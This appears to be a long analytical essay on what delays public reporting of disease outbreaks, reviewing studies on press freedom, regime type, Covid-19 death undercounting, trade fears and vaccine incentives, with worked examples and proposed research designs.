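Tsai and colleagues measured how many days WHO's reports lagged behind ProMED's. They matched 423 pairs of reports from 2003 to mid-2009, then removed those in which ProMED had taken its post from WHO, which left 322 pairs. WHO reported an average of 4.09 days after ProMED, but individual gaps ranged from 37 days earlier to 54 days later. They measured transparency by Freedom House's civil liberties rating, which covers freedom of expression but also the rule of law, freedom of association and personal rights.

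A gap counted as long if it exceeded 3 days, the total time the Regulations allow for assessing and notifying an event, and 116 gaps were long. The odds of a long gap were 10.57 times as high in free countries as in countries that were not free (95% interval 1.71–65.20), and 5.77 times as high in partly free countries (1.07–31.19). These intervals are very wide. If 10% of reports from countries that were not free had long gaps, an odds ratio of 10.57 would imply 54% in free countries, with an interval from 16% to 88%.

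The odds ratio for each later year is 1.40, which should mean that long gaps became more common, yet Tsai and colleagues conclude that the gap shrank. A few very long gaps may have raised the average for 2003, or the years may have been in reverse order in the model. The main finding doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because the simple averages also show the longest gaps in free countries.

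To see how this fits with shorter lags, let *I* be the number of days from onset to the first informal report, and *W* the number of days from onset to WHO's report. The public first hears of the outbreak after *I* or *W* days, whichever is smaller. The gap that Tsai and colleagues measured is *W* − *I*. If a free press makes the informal report earlier and WHO's report stays where it was, the public hears sooner and the gap grows. Here are two invented outbreaks:

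| | Country with a free press | Country with a censored press |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 1 March | 1 March |
| First informal report | 9 March | 18 March |
| WHO's report | 19 March | 19 March |
| Days until the public hears | 8 | 17 |
| Gap between the reports | 10 | 1 |

The country with the free press has the wider gap, but its public hears about the outbreak nine days earlier. The other country's gap is small because informal sources have almost nothing to publish until officials are ready to report.

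Tsai and colleagues partly explain their result this way, but they also suggest that officials in free and highly developed countries are slower because more people and procedures are involved. The gap alone can't distinguish the two explanations. If the informal report came on 18 March and WHO's on 28 March, the gap would again be 10 days, but the public would have heard no earlier than in the censored country.

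Some of the gap may come from officials waiting for details. Bahk and colleagues compared official and informal first reports and found that official reports with more information came a median of 6.78 days after the informal ones, while those with the same information came 0.85 days after. But more facts emerge as an outbreak goes on, so a late report would tend to contain more even if nobody had waited on purpose.

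Researchers could test the explanations with the data that Tsai and colleagues used. Those reports were matched partly by date of onset, so researchers should be able to calculate *I* and *W* separately for many of the 322 pairs. If a free press explains the wider gap, *I* should be shorter in free countries and *W* about the same. If slow officials explain it, *W* should be longer.

If press freedom speeds reporting, informal sources should also report outbreaks first more often where the press is free, but the regional counts in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* only partly fit this. Informal sources were first in 27% of outbreaks in the Eastern Mediterranean and 33% in Africa, compared with 45% in Europe and 48% in the Americas. But the share was 49% in the Western Pacific, which includes China and Vietnam, where governments control the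 press. The counts are also small, with only 20 outbreaks in Europe.

### Later research

A later study tested both variables again and found no clear effect on speed. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) examined seasonal influenza in 24 countries from 2013 to 2019, using news reports from HealthMap and a similar WHO system. It measured how much of each outbreak was still to come when the number of reports rose enough to signal it. Neither press freedom nor internet use improved the models of timeliness enough to be kept as a predictor. In HealthMap, detection came earlier in countries with more news reports.

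This is only weak evidence against an effect, because governments have little reason to hide ordinary influenza and journalists have little reason to report it quickly. In addition, the internet variable was the total number of users in a country, which largely reflects population size.

Most research on media freedom during the Covid-19 pandemic concerns the accuracy of official figures or how people responded to them. *Anti-clustering in the national SARS-CoV-2 daily infection counts* (Roukema, 2021) found that countries with less press freedom tended to publish unusually smooth case counts. Real counts jump from day to day, so this smoothness suggests that somebody adjusted them. *The Political Economy of Lockdown* (Besley and Dray, 2022) found that people in countries with free media went out less as deaths rose, but found no significant change in countries with censored media. *Why media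 freedom matters* (Zinnbauer, 2024) reviews the benefits of a free press, but its health chapter cites no research on how quickly outbreaks become public.

Claims about how press freedom affected reporting speed in the pandemic mostly rest on one case, China. Reporters Without Borders argued that a free Chinese press could have prevented the pandemic, according to The Independent's *Free press in China could have helped prevent coronavirus pandemic, says watchdog*. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* describes a search on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, that found no media reports of "Wuhan pneumonia" before 31 December 2019 and very few from then until 19 January. The paper attributes this to a media blockade. However, the search would have missed deleted articles and reports that used another name for the disease. There would also have been no reports if journalists had not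 yet heard of the outbreak.

Comparing news outlets within China avoids some of these problems, because they work under the same national government. *Conditional transparency* (Xi, Chen and Ng, 2021) found that from 1 to 20 January 2020, outlets in places with more travel to and from Wuhan tended to cover the outbreak's severity less. Journalists there were presumably better placed to learn about the outbreak, so political pressure is a more likely explanation than ignorance. But the outbreak was already public by then, so the result can't show whether censorship delayed the first report.

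Business news provides more direct evidence of delay. *Newspaper Censorship in China* studies scandals over "tunneling", in which controlling shareholders siphon off a company's assets. It finds that censorship blocked some of the news and delayed its effect on share prices. Censors may well treat outbreaks the same way, but patients, doctors and other countries can also make an outbreak public, and newspaper censors do not control them.

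### A design that would isolate the effect of the press

A better test would follow the same countries for many years and compare those where press freedom changed with those where it did not. One possible model is:

ln(1 + lag) = country effect + year effect + *β* × press freedom + *γ* × internet use + error

The country effect accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, and the year effect accounts for improvements that all countries share. The remaining variation shows whether reporting changed more in countries where press freedom or internet use changed. Suppose a government closes its independent newspapers and the typical lag rises from 10 days to 13, while in similar countries it falls from 10 days to 8. The estimated effect of the closures is 5 days rather than 3, because the lag would probably have fallen without them.

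The test should measure the lag from discovery to the first public report, and record the dates of the first informal and official reports separately. As a check, it should also measure how long laboratories take to test samples, which journalists hardly influence. If that time also appears to shorten when the press becomes freer, the model is probably picking up better surveillance. The list of outbreaks should come from a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as later investigations by outside experts, because otherwise the list will miss hidden outbreaks and make censored countries look faster than they are.

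The effect of a free press may also depend on surveillance capacity. Costa and Kahn, in *Death and the Media*, found that when typhoid was common in American cities, newspaper coverage of it rose with the death counts that governments announced. If journalists rely on official figures, a freer press won't do much to speed up news of outbreaks that health workers have not noticed. Researchers should therefore estimate the effect separately for countries with strong and weak surveillance.

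Even this design may not separate the effects of press freedom from those of political change. Governments often free or restrict the press around a coup or a change of regime, and a new health minister may also handle outbreaks differently. Events that interrupt the work of journalists but not of health ministries would be more informative. Zinnbauer describes research on 52 media strikes in four European countries, during which stock market trading fell. A similar study could compare how long outbreaks took to become public during strikes and at other times.

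Weekends are less suitable because outbreak news drops when many health offices are also closed, so either could cause a delay. *Quantifying the effect of media limitations on outbreak data* (Scales, Zelenev and Brownstein, 2013) found 58% fewer outbreak reports from Google News on Saturdays than in midweek, and 66% fewer on Sundays. A big unrelated story, such as a sports tournament, would distract journalists without distracting health officials, but the effect may be too small to help. In the same study, a 50% rise in influenza reports was associated with only a 4% fall in reports on other diseases, and only in one of the two news feeds.

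Any of these tests would need many outbreaks. With two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of *r* at the 5% significance level requires about 31.4/(ln *r*)² outbreaks. That is about 190 for a ratio of 1.5 and 940 for a ratio of 1.2, or more if many come from the same few countries. The global studies include only about 20 outbreaks a year, and few of those happen where press freedom has just changed. National 7-1-7 reviews cover far more outbreaks and already record when officials detected each one. They would be much more useful for this question if they also recorded the date of the first public report.

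## How to compare reporting speed in democracies and autocracies

Nobody has shown that democracies report outbreaks faster than autocracies. The main global data show no consistent pattern, and the regions and diseases involved could explain much of the difference they do show. The evidence that autocracies undercounted Covid-19 deaths is stronger, but a government can report an outbreak quickly and then publish false figures.

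### Delays by polity score

Kluberg and colleagues divided outbreaks into four groups by the country's polity score in the year of the outbreak, then compared the groups. The score runs from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to 10 for a full democracy. Scores were missing for 11% of outbreaks.

| Polity score | Outbreaks | Median days to discovery (95% interval) | Median days to public communication (95% interval) | Difference between the medians |
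|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 67 | 17 (10–23.3) | 23 (17–30) | 6 |
| 1 to 7 | 84 | 23.5 (15–32) | 32 (26–48) | 8.5 |
| −2 to 0 | 67 | 35 (22.3–51) | 47 (33–64) | 12 |
| −10 to −3 | 87 | 10 (4–22) | 32.5 (22.3–44.5) | 22.5 |

Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across the four groups, and the intervals for the most and least democratic groups overlap for both delays. The least democratic states discovered outbreaks fastest, and the slowest states fell between the most and least democratic. The last column grows as countries become less democratic, which suggests that autocracies find outbreaks quickly and then keep them quiet, though Kluberg and colleagues did not draw this conclusion.

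The last column is also weak evidence of withholding because the difference between two medians can be far from the median delay. Suppose officials in the least democratic group discovered 43 outbreaks within 10 days, one more on day 10, and the other 43 after day 33. If they announced the one from day 10 on day 33 and every other outbreak on the day they discovered it, the medians would be 10 and 33 days, almost exactly as in the table, although officials held back only one outbreak out of 87. The real data are surely less extreme, but the medians alone can't show how long governments typically waited.

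The mix of regions could produce much of the pattern. The least democratic group includes China and Vietnam, in the Western Pacific, where the median times to discovery and public communication are 5 and 19 days, compared with 27 and 43 in Africa. If a third of the group's outbreaks were in the Western Pacific, the rest had Africa's medians, and the hazard in each region was constant over time, the group's medians would be about 15 and 32 days, both well within the intervals in the table. This doesn't rule out withholding, because any delay by Chinese officials is already part of the Western Pacific's 19 days. But the polity scores may add little information beyond region.

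Bird flu could widen the difference further. The H5 type accounts for 39 outbreaks in the whole sample, many of them in East Asia, and it often puts people in hospital. Because a hospital visit can count as discovery, the 10 days may partly measure how soon patients sought care. Counting this way would also make the first MERS case in Saudi Arabia, a monarchy, look like three months of withholding, even though the case was undiagnosed.

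Outbreaks that autocracies never disclosed would make them look faster than they were. Before the reform of the International Health Regulations, WHO posted an outbreak in its bulletin only if the country confirmed it, as Ge points out. It would not take many hidden outbreaks to change the result. If an undisclosed outbreak has the same chance of becoming public each day, about 56 of the least democratic group's 88 outbreaks with a communication date became public within 47 days. Adding 23 outbreaks that took longer or never became public, little more than one a year across all these countries, would raise the group's median from 32.5 days to 47, the same as in the slowest group.

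The countries in the middle are probably slow more because of limited capacity than because of secrecy. Countries with scores near zero mix democratic and authoritarian institutions, and many have weak or unstable governments. Their median time to discovery, 35 days, is the longest in the table, and most of their delay to publication comes before discovery.

### Why the type of government might matter

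A government that learns of an outbreak can announce it or hide it. Suppose that announcing it costs the government a loss *L*, in trade or popularity. If the government hides the outbreak, the news gets out anyway with probability *q*, and the government then suffers the same loss plus a punishment *P* for the concealment. A government that cares only about these costs will hide the outbreak if

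*L* > *q*(*L* + *P*), or equivalently *L*/*P* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

When *q* is 80%, hiding is worthwhile only if the loss is more than four times the punishment, but when *q* is 20%, the loss needs to exceed just a quarter of the punishment.

Democracy should raise *q*. Neumayer and Plümper (2022) argue in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* that democracies usually have health institutions that collect data independently of the government, and free media that are likely to report irregularities. Elections and opposition parties should also raise *P*, because voters can remove a government that lied to them.

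But elections can raise *L* too. A leader who faces voters in three months has a strong reason to avoid bad news, especially if the outbreak might fade by itself. Autocrats also fear bad news, because it can set off protests or a coup. Neumayer and Plümper therefore assume that all governments are tempted to hide failures. They think autocrats do so more often because they are less likely to be caught and depend less on protecting the health of the general population.

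The case for autocracies is based on central command. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, note that autocratic leaders need fewer people's consent and can impose measures that would be illegal or unpopular elsewhere. This argument is mainly about responding to an outbreak, but central command may also help detect one, for instance if the government orders every hospital to report unusual pneumonia and has the staff to enforce the order. However, local officials who fear punishment for bad news may not pass it on, so the national government may learn of an outbreak late.

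The theory therefore doesn't settle which type of government should report first. Ge's results on the number of outbreak reports are also mixed. Ge mainly studied states that are politically isolated from the United States, but also tested whether the treaty reform affected democracies differently. After the reform, the number of reports seemed to grow less in more democratic states when the model left out isolation, but more when the model included it. Neither result was significant at the 5% level, and a count of reports doesn't measure how quickly they came.

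### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic is the best-known case of an autocracy suppressing news of an outbreak. Published dates for the first known onset range from 1 to 11 December 2019. The table uses 8 December, the date in the joint investigation by WHO and China.

| Stage | Date | Days after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: a hospital doctor reports unusual pneumonia cases to local health authorities | 27 December | 19 |
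| First public report: internal notices from the city's health commission leak, and ProMED posts about the outbreak | 30 December | 22 |
| The health commission announces the outbreak, and WHO learns of it | 31 December | 23 |
| Chinese officials send WHO information about the cases | 3 January | 26 |
| WHO's bulletin reports the outbreak | 5 January | 28 |
| Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people | 20 January | 43 |
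| Authorities ban travel out of Wuhan | 23 January | 46 |

By the usual measures, discovery in this case took 19 days, close to the global median of 20, and public communication took 22 days, faster than the median of 32. The first public report of SARS took 86 days. Some patients were in hospital by mid-December, so counting hospital visits as discovery would increase the gap between discovery and the first public report from 3 days to about two weeks.

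Officials also deserve less credit than the measured speed suggests, because the news leaked a day before they announced it. Knutsen and Kolvani describe how the authorities censored social media and detained health workers who tried to raise the alarm. For much of January, Wuhan's health commission reported no evidence of spread between people and no infections among health workers. About five million people left the city before the travel ban.

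Most of the harm from suppression probably came after the first public report, when the period measured as communication delay had already ended. Officials took another 21 days to confirm that the virus spread between people. They may have needed some of that time to establish this, but detaining doctors can only have made it harder. To measure this kind of delay, researchers also need the date when officials published the information people most needed to protect themselves.

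A democracy can be much slower at the earlier stage of detecting an outbreak. The 2017 chikungunya outbreak around Rome went undetected for 72 days, almost four times as long as the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan. Elections and a free press don't help much if doctors have not recognised the disease. Comparing only the total delays would therefore make Italy look more secretive than China.

### Did autocracies undercount Covid-19 deaths?

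Covid-19 gave researchers a rare chance to check governments' figures by comparing official Covid-19 deaths with excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would predict. Excess mortality far above the official count suggests that the count is too low. It doesn't prove manipulation, because a country may lack tests, and excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were full.

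Knutsen and Kolvani compared up to 175 countries, using *The Economist*'s estimates of excess mortality up to September 2021. They measured democracy on the Varieties of Democracy project's scale from 0 to 1. The figures are average deaths per 100,000 people.

| | Official Covid-19 deaths | Deaths missing from the official count | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy score of 0.5 or more | 116 | 51 | 69% |
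| Democracy score below 0.5 | 39 | 152 | 20% |

Official figures made autocracies look far more successful than democracies, mostly because autocracies' figures left out more deaths. After adjusting for state capacity, income, population and age structure, Knutsen and Kolvani estimate that moving from the bottom to the top of the democracy scale reduces the undercount by about 150 deaths per 100,000 people. They found no clear relationship between democracy and excess mortality itself.

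Many countries do not publish total deaths, so *The Economist* estimated theirs with a model. A few of the model's 121 indicators measure democracy. Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge that the model may therefore have built some of the relationship with democracy into the data.

Neumayer and Plümper's main sample largely avoids this problem because it includes only the 93 countries that published total deaths. Using monthly data from March 2020 to December 2021, they found that the most autocratic countries missed 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic ones. They adjusted for reported infections, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of restrictions and government effectiveness. When they added countries with modelled death totals, bringing the total to 158, the estimated effect of democracy fell by about 40% but remained significant.

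They say that in a country of 50 million people, the difference would amount to 57,150 deaths over the whole period. That seems to be a mistake. A difference of 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month would be 6,350 deaths a month in such a country, which adds up to 57,150 after nine months and about 140,000 after all 22.

The result also depends somewhat on the measure of democracy. With the polity scale that Kluberg and colleagues used, the result was marginally significant among the 93 countries and not significant in the larger sample.

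Other methods give similar results. *Regime type and data manipulation* (2024) uses three indicators of manipulation for nearly all sovereign states. Two of them are based on unnatural patterns in the daily figures, such as counts that vary too little, and so do not rely on excess mortality. More democratic countries showed fewer signs of manipulation on all three. *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) found that autocracies did not necessarily have fewer deaths once the analysis accounted for how openly governments publish data.

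Elections may be part of the reason. Kpeli, Schulze and Zakharov (2024), in *Elections and (mis)reporting of COVID-19 mortality*, studied 94 countries in 2020, 24 of which expected a presidential election within the next two years. The pandemic's arrival had nothing to do with election calendars, so this comes closer to an experiment than a simple comparison of regimes does. An upcoming presidential election reduced the undercount by about 1.9% of a normal year's deaths, or about 1,900 deaths in a country where 100,000 people usually die each year. Upcoming parliamentary elections had no effect.

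Kpeli and colleagues attribute this result to democracies alone. The effect is statistically significant only in countries with a democracy score above about 0.5, but the difference in the effect between more and less democratic countries is not significant (*p* = 0.35). With another democracy index, the difference is closer to significance (*p* = 0.06). The study therefore provides stronger evidence that elections encourage honest counting than that this happens only in democracies. It still counts against the idea that elected leaders hide more bad news just before elections.

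### Accuracy is not speed

These studies measure how many deaths governments left out of official counts over one or two years, not how soon they announced their first cases. A country can do well on one and badly on the other.

The incentives for delaying a first report also differ from those for understating deaths. A first report can lead other countries to close their borders, so a government may gain by delaying it. By mid-2020, almost every country had already reported Covid-19 cases, and a low death count mainly protected the government's reputation at home. A government willing to falsify its death count may well be willing to delay a first report too, but the studies do not test this.

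A late or incomplete count is not always deliberate. Peru, a democracy, at first counted Covid-19 deaths only among people who had tested positive, although it could not test everyone with symptoms. When the government widened the definition, the official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764. Knutsen and Kolvani treat this as involuntary undercounting, and the government corrected it in public. By contrast, Belarus stopped publishing total deaths in June 2020. Leaked passport data later suggested that its excess mortality was about 14 times the official Covid-19 toll.

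### What a sound comparison would hold constant

Researchers should first compare outbreaks of the same disease, in the same region and period. Tsai and colleagues came close by studying only bird flu and H1N1 influenza, but they measured the time between two sources' reports rather than the time until the public heard of an outbreak. A Cox model can handle several diseases at once by giving each its own baseline hazard, so that cholera outbreaks in democracies, for example, are compared only with cholera outbreaks in autocracies.

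The countries compared also have to have similar surveillance capacity, which researchers should measure before the outbreak. Knutsen and Kolvani argue that accurate reporting needs both the ability to collect information and the will to publish it. If this also holds for speed, democracy will make little difference where nobody can detect outbreaks and more where surveillance is good. A single average effect for all countries would not show this variation.

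A researcher who wants to know democracy's total effect on reporting speed, however, should leave press freedom out of the model. McAlarnen and colleagues linked press freedom to shorter lags, and it may be one of the main ways in which democracy speeds up reporting. Holding it constant would remove that part of democracy's effect. The researcher should add it only to find out whether elections affect reporting speed in some other way.

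As in a test of press freedom, the comparison should measure the time from the first alarm to the first public report of each outbreak. The list should not be limited to outbreaks that governments confirmed, because that would leave out the ones they hid best.

The existing datasets are probably too small for all of this analysis. The most and least democratic groups in Kluberg and colleagues' sample together have 154 outbreaks, enough to reliably detect a hazard ratio of about 1.6 according to the sample-size formula used for press freedom. With only the 39 outbreaks of H5 bird flu, the ratio would have to be about 2.5, even if the outbreaks were split equally between democracies and autocracies.

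## How to tell governments that cannot report from those that will not

Some governments hold back news of outbreaks that they could report, but nobody seems to have measured how many days this adds to the usual delay. The main evidence comes from three studies, which all found that governments' reporting depends on what they stand to lose or gain by it. The most convincing result is that many African countries began reporting meningitis once a report could bring them vaccine.

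Weak surveillance and reluctance to report can cause the same delay. Suppose a country notifies WHO 40 days after the first patient falls ill. Its only laboratory may have needed most of that time to identify the virus, or the health ministry may have had the result on day 10 and kept quiet for a month. If other countries offered compensation for lost trade, the reluctant ministry would report much sooner, while the country with the slow laboratory would still take 40 days. A good test therefore needs a change that affects the incentive to report but not the ability to detect outbreaks.

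### How often countries impose bans

Governments have good reason to expect trade or travel bans after a major outbreak. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) found that about a quarter of states restricted trade or travel against WHO's advice during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and about as many did so during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. When WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it recommended against travel restrictions. By the end of March, every state bound by the International Health Regulations had disregarded this advice, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022).

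States agreed to follow WHO's recommendations on border measures, with some exceptions, but they face no real penalty for ignoring them. Worsnop calls this a commitment problem. All states benefit if outbreak countries report early, so they would all like to promise not to overreact. But once a report arrives, each government is under pressure at home to close the border. The outbreak country knows this, so it doesn't believe the promise.

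WHO's own warnings may make bans more likely. Worsnop and colleagues found that more states imposed their first Covid-19 restrictions in the days after WHO declared an emergency, and in the days after it called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, than at other times. The pattern remained when they accounted for the spread of the disease, media coverage and other events. Several governments, including those of the United States and Japan, cited one of WHO's announcements as a reason for their restrictions. But WHO issues these warnings when an outbreak is getting worse, so governments may have been reacting to the outbreak itself.

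These figures cover only three very large emergencies. A cholera outbreak in one country probably provokes far fewer bans, so the figures overstate the risk for most of the outbreaks in the global delay studies. They also don't measure the damage from bans, and a ban by one major trading partner can cost a country more than bans by forty distant states.

### Do countries with more to lose report later?

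*Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) tested whether governments reported outbreaks late from 1996 to 2014 because they were unable or unwilling to report sooner. Reporting lags were significantly longer in countries more exposed to trade and in those with more domestic political opposition. A larger agricultural sector was "negatively associated with reporting", which presumably means lags were longer there too. Worsnop concludes that unwillingness delays reports and that better surveillance alone may not speed them up.

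In theory, political opposition could speed up reporting or slow it down, because opponents can attack a government both for hiding an outbreak and for the outbreak itself. The longer lags found with opposition suggest that governments worry more about being attacked for the outbreak.

The main objection to the study is that it compares countries that differ in their ability to detect outbreaks. Countries with large agricultural sectors tend to be poor and have few laboratories, which could explain their longer lags even if every official were honest. Strong opposition may be a sign of political turmoil that also disrupts the health ministry. The result for trade is harder to explain this way. Trade brings in income and foreign visitors, both of which should help a country notice outbreaks, so differences in surveillance would probably make trading countries faster.

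A better test would measure the time to discover an outbreak separately from the time to report it once discovered. If fear of bans causes the longer lags, trade exposure should mainly lengthen the time between discovery and the report.

Kluberg and colleagues' data cover the same years and include dates for both stages. With about 347 outbreaks, divided equally between countries with high and low trade exposure, the smallest hazard ratio that could be reliably detected is about 1.35, using the same sample-size formula as for press freedom. If the hazard is constant, this means the median delay differs by about a quarter between the two groups.

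### When reporting meningitis became costly, and then paid

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) came closer to the ideal test by following the same countries as the drawbacks and benefits of reporting changed. It used reports of meningococcal meningitis, a bacterial infection of the lining of the brain, from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002.

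The disease broke out during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, and from 1988 Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine had cost $55 in 1987, too much for many travellers, and Saudi authorities reportedly focused on pilgrims from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. But officials did not enforce the rules strictly, and many pilgrims entered unvaccinated, so the added difficulty may have been modest.

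A large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996 led WHO to form a group that supplied subsidised vaccine only to countries that could show that weekly cases in the affected districts had crossed an epidemic threshold. This changed the incentive in the opposite direction, because a country now had to report its outbreak to get the vaccine.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases in each year from 1980 to 2002. They calculated the yearly change in the share of countries reporting and compared each policy period with the years before 1988. Measles served as a control because neither policy changed the incentive to report it. If health ministries had lost staff, reports of both diseases should have fallen.

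The table gives the yearly change in percentage points, compared with the trend before 1988. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Period | Meningitis | Measles | Meningitis relative to measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim vaccination rules, 1989–1995 | −5.0 (−8.3 to −1.7) | −1.6 (−4.1 to 0.9) | −3.4 (−7.5 to 0.7) |
| Vaccine supply, 1997–2002 | +6.2 (2.7 to 9.7) | −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.6) | +6.6 (2.7 to 10.5) |

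These are large changes. A fall of 5 points a year for seven years adds up to 35 points, or about 19 of the 54 countries. A rise of 6.2 points a year for six years adds up to 37 points, or about 20 countries.

The evidence that the pilgrim rules discouraged reporting is fairly weak. The fall in the number of countries reporting meningitis cases, relative to measles, is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The number would probably have fallen after its 1987 peak even without the rules, because meningitis epidemics in the region return every 5 to 12 years. The comparison with measles doesn't correct for this because measles has its own cycle.

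Most of the countries that stopped reporting were outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that these countries could credibly claim to have no cases, while Saudi Arabia would not have believed the same claim from a country in the belt. They add that if vaccination had reduced the disease, reporting should have fallen just as much among the countries with the most cases. But countries that usually have few cases are also the most likely to have none in a quiet year, so honest reporting could produce the same pattern.

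Another comparison offers at most weak support for their explanation. The fall was 5.4 points a year in Muslim countries, which they define as those where more than 1% of the population is Muslim, and 2.4 points a year elsewhere. Judging by the number of observations, the second group had only six countries. The interval for its estimate runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 9, so the two groups may not differ at all.

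The evidence for the vaccine reward is stronger. The number of countries reporting cases kept rising after the 1996 epidemic, when the disease's natural cycle should have reduced it, as it may have done after 1987. Vaccination should also have reduced the number of outbreaks, so the rise probably understates how much more willing countries became to report.

But part of the rise may be due to a standard method for reporting meningitis, which WHO introduced at the same time as the reward and which may have improved countries' ability to report. Laxminarayan and colleagues think the method can't explain the whole rise, because it should have helped belt countries most, and the rise was larger outside the belt. But belt countries had less room to improve. On average, 82% of them had reported cases in any given year between 1966 and 1979, compared with 65% of the others.

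The study also doesn't measure speed. A country that reported an epidemic in its first week counts the same as one that reported it six months later in the same year. The vaccine scheme probably rewarded speed as well, because vaccine does more good early in an epidemic, but we can't tell from these data whether it made reports faster.

### When WHO could publish without consent

Ge studied a change that made concealment less useful: the power WHO gained under the revised Regulations to publish without the affected country's consent. Ge built a model of how this should affect reporting, with three players who act in turn:

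1. The leader of the outbreak country learns whether the outbreak is severe and decides whether to report it.
2. WHO, which also knows how severe the outbreak is, sees the leader's choice and decides whether to publish.
3. The international community, meaning powerful states such as the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, sees only what the other two reveal. It then chooses how much aid *m* to send and how strict a ban *b* to impose, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

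Severity *θ* is 1 for a severe outbreak and 0 otherwise. Leaving out some fixed administrative costs, the payoffs are:

- Leader: −*θ*(1 − *m*) − *b*, minus a small reputation cost *ε* if the leader and WHO act differently
- WHO: −*θ*(1 − *m* − *b*), minus a cost *p* if the leader and WHO act differently
- International community: −*θ*(1 − *m* − *b*) − *α*[*θ*(1 − *m*) + *b*] − *γm*²/2 − *λb*²/2

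Aid reduces the damage at home, and both aid and bans stop the disease from spreading abroad. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the outbreak country is integrated with the powerful states, so that its losses also hurt them. The costs of aid and bans depend on *γ* and *λ*, and Ge assumes that aid costs more. The cost *p* represents WHO's lack of authority, and the reform lowered *p*.

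When the international community knows that an outbreak is severe, it increases aid and bans until a little more of either would cost as much as it gains. This gives:

*m* = (1 + *α*)/*γ* and *b* = (1 − *α*)/*λ*

More integrated countries therefore receive more aid and face weaker bans. Suppose that *γ* is 3 and *λ* is 2:

| | Integration of 0.1 | Integration of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid | 0.37 | 0.60 |
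| Bans | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Leader's payoff if the outbreak stays hidden | −1 | −1 |
| Leader's payoff after reporting | −1.08 | −0.50 |
| Leader's payoff if the leader conceals and WHO publishes | −1.08 − *ε* | −0.50 − *ε* |

The isolated country conceals the outbreak because it would lose more from bans than it would gain from aid, while the integrated country gains from reporting. The loss from bans equals the gain from aid at an integration of (*γ* − *λ*)/(*γ* + *λ*) = 0.2.

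WHO publishes a concealed outbreak if it gains more from the aid and bans that follow than it loses by overriding the leader (*m* + *b* > *p*). For the isolated country, *m* + *b* is about 0.82. If *p* is 1, WHO stays silent and concealment works. If the reform lowers *p* below 0.82, WHO will publish, so the leader can no longer avoid the bans by concealing the outbreak and reports it to protect their reputation. The isolated country is then worse off than before the reform, because its payoff falls from −1 to −1.08.

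Making aid cheaper would also end concealment, without making the isolated country worse off. If *γ* fell from 3 to 2, the isolated country would receive aid of 0.55 and face bans of 0.45, so it would choose to report. The vaccine supply scheme for meningitis worked similarly.

The model depends heavily on WHO always knowing about the outbreak. If WHO instead learns of it with probability *q*, the isolated country still gains by concealing it when *q* is less than 0.083/(0.083 + *ε*), where 0.083 is what the country loses by reporting. With a reputation penalty *ε* of 0.01, the country gains by concealing unless WHO has at least an 89% chance of finding out. WHO's legal authority to publish may therefore do little to encourage reporting of outbreaks in remote areas that its informal sources rarely cover.

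### Did isolated countries report more after the reform?

Ge tested the prediction on 151 countries by counting each country's reports in Disease Outbreak News for every year from 1996 to 2019. The count left out H1N1 influenza, which had produced repeated updates for more than a hundred countries. The average was about one report per country a year, but 74% of the yearly counts were zero.

Ge measures a country's isolation by how far its voting record at the United Nations is from that of the United States. Ge chose this measure after examining border restrictions in 2020 and 2021, when countries were more likely to restrict travel from states that voted differently from them. Trade ties had no consistent effect on these restrictions.

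The regression asks whether reports increased more in isolated countries after 2005, when states adopted the new Regulations. The outcome is the logarithm of 1 plus the number of reports. The coefficients show how much more it rose for each standard deviation of isolation, with standard errors in brackets:

| What the model accounts for | Isolation in the previous year | Average isolation before the reform |
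|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries and between years | 0.073 (0.030) | 0.055 (0.028) |
| The same, plus income, population, trade, regime type and other features | 0.078 (0.036) | 0.049 (0.035) |
| Country features and a linear trend for each country, without year effects | 0.261 (0.065) | 0.252 (0.054) |
| The same, plus a quadratic trend for each country | 0.325 (0.064) | 0.357 (0.061) |

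The reform could have changed how countries vote, so Ge also used a measure of isolation from before the reform. With that measure, the first two coefficients are not significant at the 5% level.

For a country with one report a year, a coefficient of 0.073 means a rise to about 1.15 reports a year (2 × e^0.073 − 1), and a coefficient of 0.325 means a rise to about 1.77. The evidence is fairly consistent that isolated countries' reports increased more, but the estimated size of the increase depends greatly on how the model treats trends.

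One possible explanation is that WHO began to publish outbreaks that governments were still hiding. To test this, Ge read all the reports and removed those with no sign of government cooperation, and the pattern remained. Reports without such signs also became much rarer from 2006, which fits the idea that the threat of publication was enough to make governments cooperate.

Isolated countries may also have reported more because their surveillance improved. Ge thinks this is unlikely because reports rose immediately after 2005, and building surveillance capacity takes time. But SARS had already prompted some countries to start investing in it. Ge also accounted for hospital beds and basic sanitation, but neither measures how well a country detects outbreaks.

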